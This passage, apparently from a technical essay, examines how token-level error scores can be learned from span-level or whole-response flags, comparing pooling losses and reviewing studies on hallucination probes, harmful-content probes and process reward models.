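Real tokens are not independent. Sabato and Tishby (2012), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, call the independence assumption very limiting because a bag usually describes an object with internal structure. A sentence has such structure, and each harmless token in it has its own flip rate, which depends on how often errors occur nearby.

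If the model divides badly, the "=" in "180 / 3 =" will often share a sentence with a wrong number. If this happens 60% of the time and readers flag every error, "=" will be labeled bad 60% of the time, although the average for harmless tokens is 8.1%. Correcting its score with the average rate gives (0.60 − 0.081) / 0.919, or 0.56, so the classifier would still rate "=" as more likely bad than not. The flip rate also changes with the policy. The worse policy from the first section writes "50" after this prefix 98 times in 100, so under that policy a harmless "=" would be labeled bad at least 98% of the time.

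This kind of noise is also common outside language. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a statistical test that found that label errors in Clothing1M, a widely used set of clothing photographs, depend on the photograph. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that without clean labels or strong assumptions, no method can guarantee an error rate below a floor proportional to the average noise rate. This is a serious limit for copied flags because, in the example, 8% of all labels are wrong but only 1% of tokens are decisive. A method that could only guarantee an error rate near 8% could do worse than calling every token harmless, which is wrong on only 1%.

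Copying labels is more likely to work if the aim is only to rank tokens. *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2014) lets the flip rate vary from item to item. It assumes that bad items never occur in clean bags, and that every harmless item occurs in a clean bag at least some minimum share γ of the time. A bad item is then always labeled bad, while a harmless one is labeled bad with probability at most 1 − γ. A classifier that estimates these probabilities to within γ/2 will rank every bad item above every harmless one. The "=", which is labeled bad 60% of the time, therefore still ranks below the wrong number, which is labeled bad 100% of the time.

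Doran and Ray tested this by copying bag labels to instances and training a standard classifier. They measured accuracy and AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On artificial data with γ = 0.1, the classifier could reach an AUC of 0.95 while its accuracy stayed below 50.2%. On twelve image tasks, copying was less accurate than methods designed for bags but matched the best of them on AUC. In *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (2016), they extended the tests to 55 data sets and again found support for the theory. The results suggest that copied labels can help rank tokens by how suspicious they are, even when they are useless for deciding which ones to penalize.

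Span flags violate one of these assumptions, since people miss errors. Missing errors at random doesn't change the ranking, because it lowers the share of bad labels for "=" and for the wrong number in the same proportion. But missing some kinds of error more than others can distort the ranking, and the low agreement on awkward style suggests that people do this. Suppose readers flag 90% of arithmetic errors but only 40% of awkward words. An awkward word then gets a bad label 40% of the time, while "=", which is not an error, gets one 54% of the time (0.9 × 60%), so "=" ranks higher.

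### Tokens that flags cannot separate

If γ is zero for some harmless token, even the ranking can fail. Doran and Ray give the example of someone learning what a spoon is from pictures labeled only "spoon" or "no spoon". If every picture with a spoon also has a fork, and no fork appears without a spoon, the learner can't tell which of the two the label refers to.

When two tokens, a and b, always occur in the same spans, every span has the same label whether a is bad and b is harmless or b is bad and a is harmless. This includes spans that nobody has read yet. Every possible set of flags is therefore equally likely in both cases, so no rule that uses only flags can distinguish the two cases, even with more flags of the same kind.

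Such pairs are common in generated text. As "Drink the bleach" showed, an instance often has to be a token together with its prefix. The token "km/h" with the prefix "its speed is 180 / 3 = 50" can occur only in a sentence that already contains the error. If careful readers flag whole sentences, "50" and this "km/h" always get bad labels together. The "=" comes before the error, so in another response the model may continue with "60", and the "=" then gets a good label from the clean sentence. Copying therefore penalizes harmless tokens after an error more than those before it.

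In practice, a classifier may still give "km/h" a low score, because it treats "km/h" after "= 50" much like "km/h" after "= 60", which occurs in clean sentences. But separating "km/h" from "50" this way depends on which contexts the classifier treats as alike, and that can also produce wrong scores. The token "50" often follows an equals sign in clean sentences too, such as "150 / 3 = 50", so a classifier that can't check the division may score "50" as low as "km/h".

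When tokens a and b appear in the same flagged span, a clean span that contains b but not a shows that b is fine, which leaves a as the bad token. A developer can get more clean spans by sampling several responses to the same prompt, but people have to read them all, and if they miss an error, a bad token would be treated as fine.

Shorter spans help because they leave fewer tokens that could be the error. If a flag covers only "= 50", it excludes "km/h", and the error must be in "=" or "50".

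Overlapping flags from two people can narrow the search further. If one reader marks "3 = 50" and another marks "50 km/h", the only token they share is "50". Concluding that "50" is the mistake assumes that both readers noticed the same single mistake and included it in their marks. Otherwise, the flags fit two separate mistakes equally well, one in "3" and one in "km/h". The method also fails if one reader marks only "km/h", because that mark shares no token with "3 = 50".

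### Copied labels on millions of tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested copied labels on a large body of text. They wanted to stop language models from learning dangerous knowledge, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their method removes medical text from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. A classifier marks the medical tokens, and training either ignores them or hides them from the model altogether.

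Filtering tokens worked much better than filtering whole documents. When Rathi and Radford hid the medical tokens from their largest model, it predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

The token labels used to train the classifier came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features. One feature might respond to mentions of drugs, for example, and another to the names of diseases. Claude, Anthropic's language model, described each feature and judged whether it was medical, which left about 600 features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count, not only "catheter". The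 classifier learned from 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

Rathi and Radford then asked whether token-level labels were necessary. They had Claude judge whole sentences or whole documents and copied each judgement to every token inside. When tested on single tokens, classifiers trained on these copied labels did only slightly worse than the classifier trained on token labels. They also used the classifiers to filter pretraining data for models of up to 521 million parameters. The filters trained on copied labels still worked, but they were marginally less effective, and the gap grew with the size of the model.

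The copied document labels must have been wrong for many tokens, since Rathi and Radford found that only about half the tokens in pretraining documents classed as medical were themselves medical. Yet much smaller amounts of noise were harmful in another experiment. They took their best classifier, which disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and flipped some of its decisions at random before filtering. Flipping 10% of the decisions raises the disagreement to 18.8%. Even small increases like this made filtering much less effective, although the damage levelled off once the error rate was high.

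The two results are compatible because the noise entered at different stages. The copied labels were training data for a classifier. A word like "the" occurs in both medical and non-medical documents, so over millions of tokens the classifier could learn that it isn't medical, and the wrong labels largely averaged out before filtering began. The random flips came after the classifier was trained, so they could not average out. Each flipped medical token went into the pretraining data, and the flips affected the most obviously medical words as often as borderline ones.

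A related experiment by Rathi and Radford supports this explanation. They had a weak classifier label new text and trained a stronger one on those labels. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one with token labels but did worse than it with document labels, possibly because a document has only one label, while its tokens have hundreds.

For span flags, the comparison suggests that training a token classifier on the copied labels works better than using the labels directly as penalties, though Rathi and Radford did not test either on a reward. Their case was also easier than most span flags in several respects. Models produced all the labels and are likely to be more consistent than annotators who overlook errors. Claude helped produce both the copied labels and the token labels used as the standard, so the comparison would not have revealed mistakes common to both. The token labels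 also spread to neighbouring words, which made the standard slightly coarse and so favoured coarse training labels.

The largest difference is that the classifiers' target was a topic, which shows up in many tokens. About half the tokens in a flagged document were medical, whereas only one in nine tokens in the flagged spans above was decisive. A topic is also easy to recognise from vocabulary and context. The word "catheter" is medical in almost any sentence, but "50" is wrong after "180 / 3 =" and right after "150 / 3 =".

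## Training token scores whose combination must match the flag

Multiple-instance learning avoids copying by using a pooled loss, which compares only the combined score of a span's tokens with the flag. With a suitable pooling rule, a classifier can match the flag on the train sentence by scoring "50" high and the other eight tokens low.

Write z_i for the raw score of token i, which can be any number, and p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−z_i)) for the same score converted to a probability that the token is bad. The pooling rule turns the p_i into a span score P. With y = 1 for a flagged span and y = 0 for a clean one, the loss is

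$$L = -\,y\log P-(1-y)\log(1-P)$$

Each training step changes z_i in proportion to −∂L/∂z_i, the push on token i. A positive push raises the token's score and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose that, partway through training, the classifier has nearly identified "50" as the mistake, scoring it 0.6 and each of the other eight tokens 0.1. Copying the sentence's flag to every token gives each token its own loss, −log p_i, which pushes its logit up with strength 1 − p_i. The strength is 0.4 for "50" and 0.9 for each harmless token, so copying pushes each harmless token up more than twice as hard as "50".

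### Five ways to combine the scores

Taking the maximum, P = max p_i, applies the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning to scores. The push is 1 − P on the highest-scoring token and zero on the rest. Here "50" gets a push of 0.4 and the harmless tokens get none.

Average pooling sets P to the mean of the p_i, and the push on each token of a flagged span is

$$\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_j p_j}$$

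This gives "50" a push of 0.17 and each harmless token 0.06. The proportions are better than under copying, but the target is wrong, because the loss reaches zero only when all nine tokens score 1. A classifier that scored "50" at 1 and everything else at 0 would average only 0.11, and the loss would penalize it as if it had missed the error. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in bags where many negative instances overshadow a few positive ones. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) calls the mean "definitely a bad" rule for combining instance scores.

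An average can be good enough when only totals are used. In *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), a model learns a cost for each step of a simulated robot's run from labels on whole runs. Training compares the average total cost of a group of unsafe runs with that of an unlabelled group. The robot then learns mostly from the runs with the lowest total costs. Assigning a cost to the wrong step has little effect on which runs these are, because it barely changes a run's total.

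Noisy-or treats the tokens as independent and computes the probability that at least one is bad:

$$P = 1-\prod_i(1-p_i), \qquad \text{push on token } i = p_i\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

In the example, P is 1 − 0.9⁸ × 0.4, or about 0.83. Each token's push is proportional to its score, so "50" gets 0.12 and each harmless token gets 0.02, but the eight harmless tokens together get 0.17. Noisy-or also depends heavily on length. Fifty tokens that each score 0.1 have a pooled score of 0.995, so on a long flagged passage the push almost disappears before the classifier has singled out any token.

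Softmax-weighted pooling is an average in which high-scoring tokens count for more:

$$P=\sum_i w_i\,p_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how much more. Near zero the rule becomes the maximum, and at very high values it becomes the plain average. Differentiating both the scores and the weights gives a push of

$$\frac{w_i}{P}\left[p_i(1-p_i)+\frac{p_i-P}{\tau}\right]$$

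With τ = 1, "50" has 63% of the weight and P is 0.41. The push is 0.65 on "50" and −0.03 on each harmless token. The harmless tokens' scores fall because lowering them shifts weight to "50", which raises the pooled score.

In attention pooling, a small separate network chooses the weights. Ilse and colleagues compute them from h_i, the vector of numbers that the main network produces for instance i, using trainable parameters V and w:

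$$a_i=\frac{\exp\{w^\top\tanh(Vh_i)\}}{\sum_j\exp\{w^\top\tanh(Vh_j)\}}$$

The weights can multiply the token scores, so that P = Σ a_i p_i. Training then adjusts both the scores and the weights. The push on a score is a_i p_i(1 − p_i)/P, and the push on the number inside its weight's exponential is a_i(p_i − P)/P. If all nine weights start equal, the scores get the same pushes as under average pooling. The weight on "50" gets a push of +0.32 and each other weight gets −0.04, so attention moves towards "50".

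The table compares the pushes for the other rules. The last two columns are for an unflagged sentence with the same scores, such as one that correctly gives 150 / 3 as 50. Comparisons work best within a row, because copying adds up nine losses while each pooled rule has one.

| Rule | Span score | Flagged: each other token | Flagged: "50" | Clean: each other token | Clean: "50" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
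| Copying | none | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0 | +0.40 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Average | 0.16 | +0.06 | +0.17 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Noisy-or | 0.83 | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Softmax-weighted, τ = 1 | 0.41 | −0.03 | +0.65 | +0.02 | −0.46 |

### What clean spans contribute

A clean span settles the label of every token in it, and noisy-or makes this explicit. For a clean span its loss is

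$$-\log(1-P) = -\sum_i \log(1-p_i)$$

which is exactly the loss that copying would give. Copying is correct here, as long as the reader missed nothing. The maximum reaches the same end more slowly. It lowers one token at a time, but as soon as that token falls below another, the other becomes the highest, and the loss reaches zero only when every score does. Softmax weighting has a small quirk, visible in the table. It briefly raises the low-scoring tokens of a clean span, because they take weight away from "50". The effect reverses once "50" has come down.

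Clean spans therefore provide much of the information needed to locate errors in flagged ones. The classifier scores every token with the same parameters, so when training lowers the scores for "its speed is" in thousands of clean sentences, it also lowers them in the flagged sentence. The score for "50" must then be high for the combined score to match the flag.

Because training relies on clean spans, a missed error changes the scores more than a correct flag does. If a reader overlooks the wrong speed, noisy-or pushes "50" down by 0.60, while a correct flag pushes it up by only 0.12, so one missed sentence cancels about five flagged ones. The imbalance shrinks during training as the harmless tokens' scores fall. Once they reach 0.01, those tokens account for little of the flag, and a correct flag pushes "50" up by 0.35.

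### Locking on to the wrong token

Scores at the start of training are close to random. Suppose "km/h" starts at 0.15 and "50" at 0.10. Training through the maximum then raises only the score for "km/h", so "km/h" is still the highest in the next flagged sentence of this kind and its score rises again. Once it reaches 0.99, the loss is almost zero and the score for "50" is still 0.10.

Whether the classifier recovers depends on whether the token it wrongly scored highly also appears in clean spans. If it had given "=" a high score, training on clean sentences containing "=" would soon lower that score. But "km/h" after a wrong speed occurs only in flagged sentences, so its score may stay high indefinitely.

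Noisy-or is gentler at first because it also raises the score of "50", but it favours whichever token is already scoring highest. When "km/h" reaches 0.99, the push on a token that scores 0.1 is at most 0.001. Ilse and colleagues warn that training on the maximum can cause vanishing gradients, and Jia and colleagues describe it as unstable and in need of a lot of data. The need for data makes sense because training on the maximum adjusts the score of only one token in a nine-token span.

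Pooled losses can also fail to teach the classifier about a second error in the same span. Suppose the model had written "its speed is 180 / 4 = 50 km/h", where both "4" and "50" are wrong. If "50" already scores 0.95, the maximum gives "4" no push, and noisy-or gives it only 0.002. The classifier must therefore learn about wrong divisors almost entirely from sentences in which no other token already has a high score. If the scores later serve as penalties, they will penalize the policy for "50" but not for "4".

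### From copied labels to the maximum

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, begin with copied labels and move gradually to the maximum. They want to detect invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. In the phrase "born in 2002", they note, perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong, but copying would also train the detector to score "born" and "in" as invented. Their loss has two terms:

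$$L=(1-\omega)\sum_{i\in T}w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

BCE is the cross-entropy loss from the start of this section, T is the set of all tokens, and S is the set of marked spans. A marked span is labeled y_s = 1 if it is invented and 0 if supported by evidence. The first term gives each token in a marked span that span's label and labels all other tokens 0. Tokens inside marked spans count ten times as much as the others. The second term applies the maximum to each marked span.

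The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the loss adjusts every token's score, which Obeso and colleagues say keeps training stable. Later the maximum concentrates the score on the most informative token of each span. This order should also reduce the risk of settling on the wrong token. Words such as "born" also occur in supported spans, so copying each span's flag to its tokens may already have given "02" a higher score than "born" by the time the maximum dominates.

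When ω reaches 1, the formula drops tokens outside the marked spans from the loss, so nothing directly keeps their scores low. This matters little for a detector that only has to score marked entities, but more for a reward, because a policy trains on every token.

The detector is a linear probe, which computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations and takes almost no compute to run. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights. Claude 4 Sonnet made the labels using web search, at about $0.70 per response, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. Half of the marked spans had five tokens or fewer, so copying a span's label to every token in it could mislabel fewer tokens than it would in a flagged paragraph.

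The table gives AUC for Llama-3.3-70B. The baselines measure how uncertain the model is, for example by sampling several continuations and checking how much their meanings differ.

| Test material | Best uncertainty baseline | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
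| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on the medical answers or the mathematics. On the long factual answers, the stronger probe found 72% of invented entities at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Probes trained only on short answers, which are much easier to label, scored about 0.10 AUC below the other probes on long ones.

These figures measure whether the detector can tell invented spans from supported ones. Each span's score is the highest score of any token in it, so a detector that always put its peak on "born" would do as well as one that put it on "02". An annotated example shows where the scores fall, but there is no count of how often the peak is on the decisive token. The results also do not show that the mixed loss helped, because neither the main paper nor its appendices include a comparison with the same probe trained on copied labels alone or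 on the maximum alone.

Some marked spans have no decisive token. The labelling model marked phrases such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy is real, and the error, if there is one, lies in the claim as a whole. Combining token scores by taking their maximum still requires at least one token in the span to score high.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer whenever any token scored above 0.5. On a set of factual questions, accuracy among attempted answers rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions attempted fell from 76% to 19%. Correct answers therefore fell from about 21% of all questions to just under 10%. Because one high score ends an answer, the rule's reliability depends on the probe's highest scores.

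Liang and Wang (2025) partially tested the loss in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*. They trained on the same kind of annotations with a loss of four terms, including a token-wise term and a softmax-weighted span term, then removed one term at a time. Removing the span term lowered AUC by only 0.013, but it lowered the share of invented tokens found at a 10% false-alarm rate by 17 percentage points. Removing the token-wise term lowered AUC by 0.37 and the share found by 44 percentage points.

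This comparison is biased towards token-wise training, which seems to come out ahead. Liang and Wang evaluate token by token, apparently against labels copied from the entities, which gives an advantage to the term trained on those labels. One of the remaining terms also penalizes high scores in general, so it may have suppressed all the scores once the token-wise term was removed. Their main results also call for caution because AUC and accuracy are identical in all eight rows that report both, although they measure different things.

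### One label for a whole exchange

Labels for harmful content often cover an entire exchange, both the user's prompt and the model's reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train linear probes on such labels to stop dangerous answers as the model writes them. The probe has to score each position using only the text so far, though the label describes the finished exchange.

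Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless text, and then one turns harmful and the other doesn't. Under copying, the score of the shared opening settles at 0.5, much as "=" looked suspicious for appearing near wrong numbers. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each position's loss:

$$L=\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

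Here z̄_t is the average raw score of the latest 16 tokens, and σ converts it to a probability. Unlike softmax-weighted pooling, this rule combines losses rather than scores. When an exchange is labelled harmful, a position in its harmless opening with a raw score of −3 gets only 0.25% of the weight of a harmful position at +3, so its low score adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight and therefore a large penalty.

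This loss gives "50" a push of 0.25 and each harmless token a push of 0.04 when applied to the nine tokens of the train sentence, without the averaging and with the weights held fixed. Copying gave pushes of 0.40 and 0.90, respectively.

The ablation used about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Probes with neither softmax weighting nor 16-token averaging let the most attacks through. Each technique helped alone, and the two together worked best. The combination also beat a running maximum and a version that shifts gradually from token scores to the running maximum, much like Obeso and colleagues' method. The ablation is the most direct evidence here against training on the maximum, although it tested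 only whether a probe catches a harmful exchange, not whether it finds the responsible token.

The averaging would make it harder to locate a single bad token. If 15 tokens have raw scores of −3, the sixteenth needs a score of +45 to raise the average to zero. Each window also passes its gradient equally to all 16 tokens, as average pooling does. This suits dangerous instructions, which usually run for many sentences, but a wrong number in an otherwise correct calculation would barely affect the average.

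### When single peaks mislead

Softmax weighting can still let a few words decide the outcome. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that such probes raise false alarms when biologists or chemists use sensitive terms for legitimate purposes. More harmless training examples from these fields hadn't solved the problem, so they changed the pooling rule. It takes the K highest window averages, with K = 8, and averages them:

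$$z_{\text{seq}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in \text{top }K}\bar z_t$$

The loss compares this one number with the label of the exchange. A second term penalizes uneven scores:

$$V=\frac{\sum_t q_t(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t q_t}, \qquad q_t=\sigma(\bar z_t/2)$$

where μ is the average of the z̄_t weighted by q_t. This is a variance in which suspicious windows count most, so an isolated spike raises it.

The table gives results on chemical weapons for probes on three language models. The measure is a version of AUC, in per cent, that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates.

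| Training loss | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Top 8 windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Top 8, variance penalty on harmless exchanges | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Top 8, variance penalty on all exchanges | 81.0 | 74.7 | 77.0 |

The gains are consistent but modest, and on Llama the results for the top-8 rule varied between runs by more than its lead over softmax weighting. Penalizing harmful exchanges as well made the results worse, probably because the evidence of harm often lies in several separate places. The gains were larger on other test sets. He and colleagues report catching 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

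The rule may require less independent evidence than it seems to. Successive windows start one token apart, so each token is in 16 of them. A single very high token score can therefore raise the scores of all the top eight windows, and only the variance penalty discourages this.

Requiring several pieces of evidence can be a mistake with span flags. If we apply the same rule to single tokens of the train sentence with K = 3, the top three are "50" and two harmless tokens, and each gets a push of 0.26. A developer who expects one wrong token per span should therefore use a rule close to the maximum. If the developer expects harm to build up over a passage, the rule should require more evidence, though it will then raise the scores of harmless tokens whenever the error is a single number.

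### Attention weights as token scores

Attention pooling produces a weight for every token, but the weights don't directly measure token-level credit. Ilse and colleagues multiply the vectors h_i by these weights and classify the weighted sum, so no token has a score of its own. They call the weights a "proxy" for such scores, but according to *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), later work has often treated them as reliable estimates of instance labels.

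The formula alone gives reasons to doubt that the weights measure how bad each token is. The weights in a span always add up to 1, so some token gets the largest weight even when nothing is wrong. Two equally bad tokens can't both have a weight above 0.5. And a weight measures how much a token counts in the judgement, in either direction, so a token that shows a sentence to be harmless, such as "don't" before "drink the bleach", may deserve a large weight.

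Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, studied theoretically whether a method that can learn to classify bags also learns to classify instances. They use the standard of PAC learnability, which requires that a method, given enough data, get within any chosen margin of the best possible error with high probability.

Rules that pool plain scores, such as the maximum and the average, pass if the instances in a bag are independent, but not in general. Attention on vectors fails because the weights depend on the whole bag, which makes the prediction for one instance depend on the features of the others. Only conjunctive pooling, as Jang and Kwon call it, passes in general. It scores each instance from its own features and applies the attention weights to those scores, giving P = Σ a_i p_i.

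That guarantee holds only if the lowest achievable error on bags equals a weighted sum of the lowest achievable errors on instances, and flagged text may not meet this condition. Also, no pooling rule can separate two tokens that always appear in the same spans. The negative results are more useful to a developer because they rule out reading credit directly from attention on vectors.

Jia and colleagues apply a form of softmax-weighted pooling to nested stretches of reasoning. They prove that, under mild assumptions, minimizing its loss with unlimited data gives the best possible instance classifier. Their bags usually had no more than a few dozen instances, and they leave open whether the method works with hundreds. A flagged sentence falls within the range they tested, but the weapons-related exchanges that He and colleagues used average about 3,000 tokens.

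An experiment on rewards shows that accuracy on bags can differ widely from accuracy on instances. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treated each run of a simulated agent as a bag, its steps as instances, and the run's total reward as the label. In one task, a treasure earned a reward only if the agent had already collected a key.

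One model predicted the total reward from a summary of the whole run. Early and colleagues then calculated its step rewards from the change in its prediction at each step. A second model scored every step during training and added up the scores to predict the total. The summary model predicted totals slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.36 against 0.39. But its error on single steps was about ten times as large, at 0.010 against 0.001, though this error varied widely between runs. A model with no memory of whether the agent had the key did almost as well on single steps as the summary model, with an error of 0.011.

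The difference also appeared in agent training. In a harder task, a spacecraft had to land, take off again and hover. The summary model was again the best at predicting totals, but agents trained on its step rewards almost never learned to hover. Of the two models with memory that scored steps during training, only one produced agents that reliably hovered.

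## Flags on reasoning steps and the first error

A pooled loss treats every item in a bag as good or bad in its own right, but reasoning steps don't always fit that description, because a later step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake, as the "200 km" did in the train solution. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in algebra. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, its later steps may be valid algebra but use the wrong x.

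Researchers often collect first-error labels for reasoning steps, which mark the earliest wrong step and leave later ones unlabelled. Most of what follows a mistake in a calculation depends on it, which makes the later steps harder to judge. This is less of a problem in a biography, where an invented date in one paragraph rarely affects how easily the next can be judged.

### Stopping at the first mistake

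The labeling instructions for PRM800K, the collection of step labels that Lightman and colleagues built, define a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, even a correct one whose arithmetic is hard to verify, so some negative steps contain no wrong token.

Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first negative step for two reasons. Stopping there kept the comparison with outcome labels simple, because on a wrong solution the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. It also kept the labeling effort similar, because without an answer key, a labeler already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct.

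"Let's Verify Step by Step" mostly showed annotators solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the annotators, labels on solutions selected this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones. In the paper's dataset, PRM800K, 14% of the solutions reach the correct answer but 73% of the steps are correct, so the wrong solutions still contain many examples of correct steps.

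The resulting reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The outcome model's training target for every token was the label of the whole solution.

First-error labels are noisy too. To join the project, annotators had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions. Zheng and colleagues set a higher standard for ProcessBench, a test set of 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Their annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could consult reference solutions. A solution stayed in the set only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on its first error or agreed that it had none. About 30% of solutions did not reach this level of agreement.

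Even among the wrong solutions that stayed, the first three annotators all agreed on where the first error was in only 67% of those for school arithmetic and 48% of those for the hardest olympiad problems. For correct solutions, they all agreed on 96% and 80%. Experts seem to find it easier to agree that a solution is correct than to agree on where a wrong one fails.

The size of a step is also partly arbitrary. Some models started a new paragraph after every short phrase, while others put several deductions into one. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the boundaries before anyone labelled the steps.

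### Judging prefixes instead of steps

The ambiguity about later steps disappears if the labels apply to prefixes, where a prefix is the question together with the first t steps. Jia and colleagues set y_t = 1 if that prefix contains an error anywhere and y_t = 0 if it doesn't. The prefix ending in "200 km" is wrong because it includes the wrong speed, so nobody has to decide whether the multiplication was right. As long as the solution never retracts anything, the labels can only change from 0 to 1:

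$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t$$

Nine steps, like nine tokens, can be labeled correct or incorrect in 512 ways, but their nine prefixes can be labeled in only ten, one for each possible first error and one for a solution with no errors. Knowing that the solution is wrong rules out the last of these, and a first-error label identifies which of the other nine applies.

The drawback is that a prefix label no longer describes the latest step. Using prefix scores directly as penalties would penalize every step after the mistake, even the sensible ones. The blame for a single step is the change y_t − y_{t−1}, which is 1 at the first error and 0 everywhere else.

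Training can also target the position of the error. If c_t is the model's probability that step t is correct when all earlier steps are, the probability that the first error falls on step j is

$$P(j) = (1-c_j)\prod_{t<j} c_t$$

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual objective as maximizing the probability of the labelled position. The formula doesn't include steps after that position, so the objective ignores them.

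### Finding the first error without step labels

Jia and colleagues propose Learnable Credit Assignment (LCA), which uses only labels for whether final answers are right or wrong. It applies multiple-instance learning, treating each solution as a bag and each of its prefixes as an instance. Because errors carry forward, a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its prefixes is wrong, which is the standard multiple-instance assumption.

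Jia and colleagues first tried maximum pooling, but it failed. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so a model can predict the answer's correctness from that prefix alone. The trained model scored almost every early prefix of a wrong solution near zero, and the score rose sharply only at the end. During training, its ability to locate errors improved at first and then collapsed.

They replaced the maximum with softmax-weighted pooling, with weights proportional to e^(p/τ), where p is a prefix's probability of being wrong. To show the difference, the table gives the loss for three sets of prefix scores on a wrong five-step solution whose first error is in step 4.

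| Scores for the five prefixes | Maximum | τ = 0.2 | τ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Only the last prefix wrong: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Every prefix wrong: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the maximum, all three have zero loss, so nothing in this solution discourages the collapse. Softmax weighting favours the correct scores over the collapsed ones, strongly at a temperature of 1.0 and only slightly at 0.2. But a high temperature also creates a large incentive to label every prefix wrong, including the three correct ones. Only correct solutions that contain the same opening steps, or steps that the model treats as similar, counteract this incentive.

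The consistency theorem therefore needs an assumption about how often correct prefixes appear in each kind of solution. For any set S of correct prefixes that occurs at all, there must be a fixed number M such that

$$\frac{P(\text{a wrong solution containing a prefix from } S)}{P(\text{a right solution containing a prefix from } S)} \le M$$

Suppose that solutions to the train problem open with the correct step "Speed is distance divided by time", and that only the division can go wrong. If a policy divides correctly four times in five, this opening appears in a quarter as many wrong solutions as right ones. With the worse policy from the first section, which gets the division wrong 98 times in 100, the opening appears in 49 times as many wrong solutions as right ones.

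Under this assumption, Jia and colleagues prove that at a low enough temperature the expected loss has a single minimum, where every wrong prefix scores 1 and every correct one scores 0 (apart from prefixes that never occur). They also prove that as a classifier's loss approaches this minimum, its scores approach those values. Neither result guarantees that training will reach the minimum.

The proof shows how low the temperature must be. With N the largest number of steps and u the solution of ue^u = (N − 1)/e, it requires

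$$\tau < \frac{1}{2(u+1)} \quad\text{and}\quad -\log\big(\tau(2u+1)\big) + M\log(1-\tau u) > 0$$

For solutions of up to ten steps, the temperature limit is about 0.24 if M is 0.25 and 0.04 if M is 49. The limit never exceeds 0.5 at any length, so the theorem doesn't cover the main experiments, which used a temperature of 1.0. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but the table still gives a concrete reason for concern about a temperature of 1.0.

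### What LCA achieved

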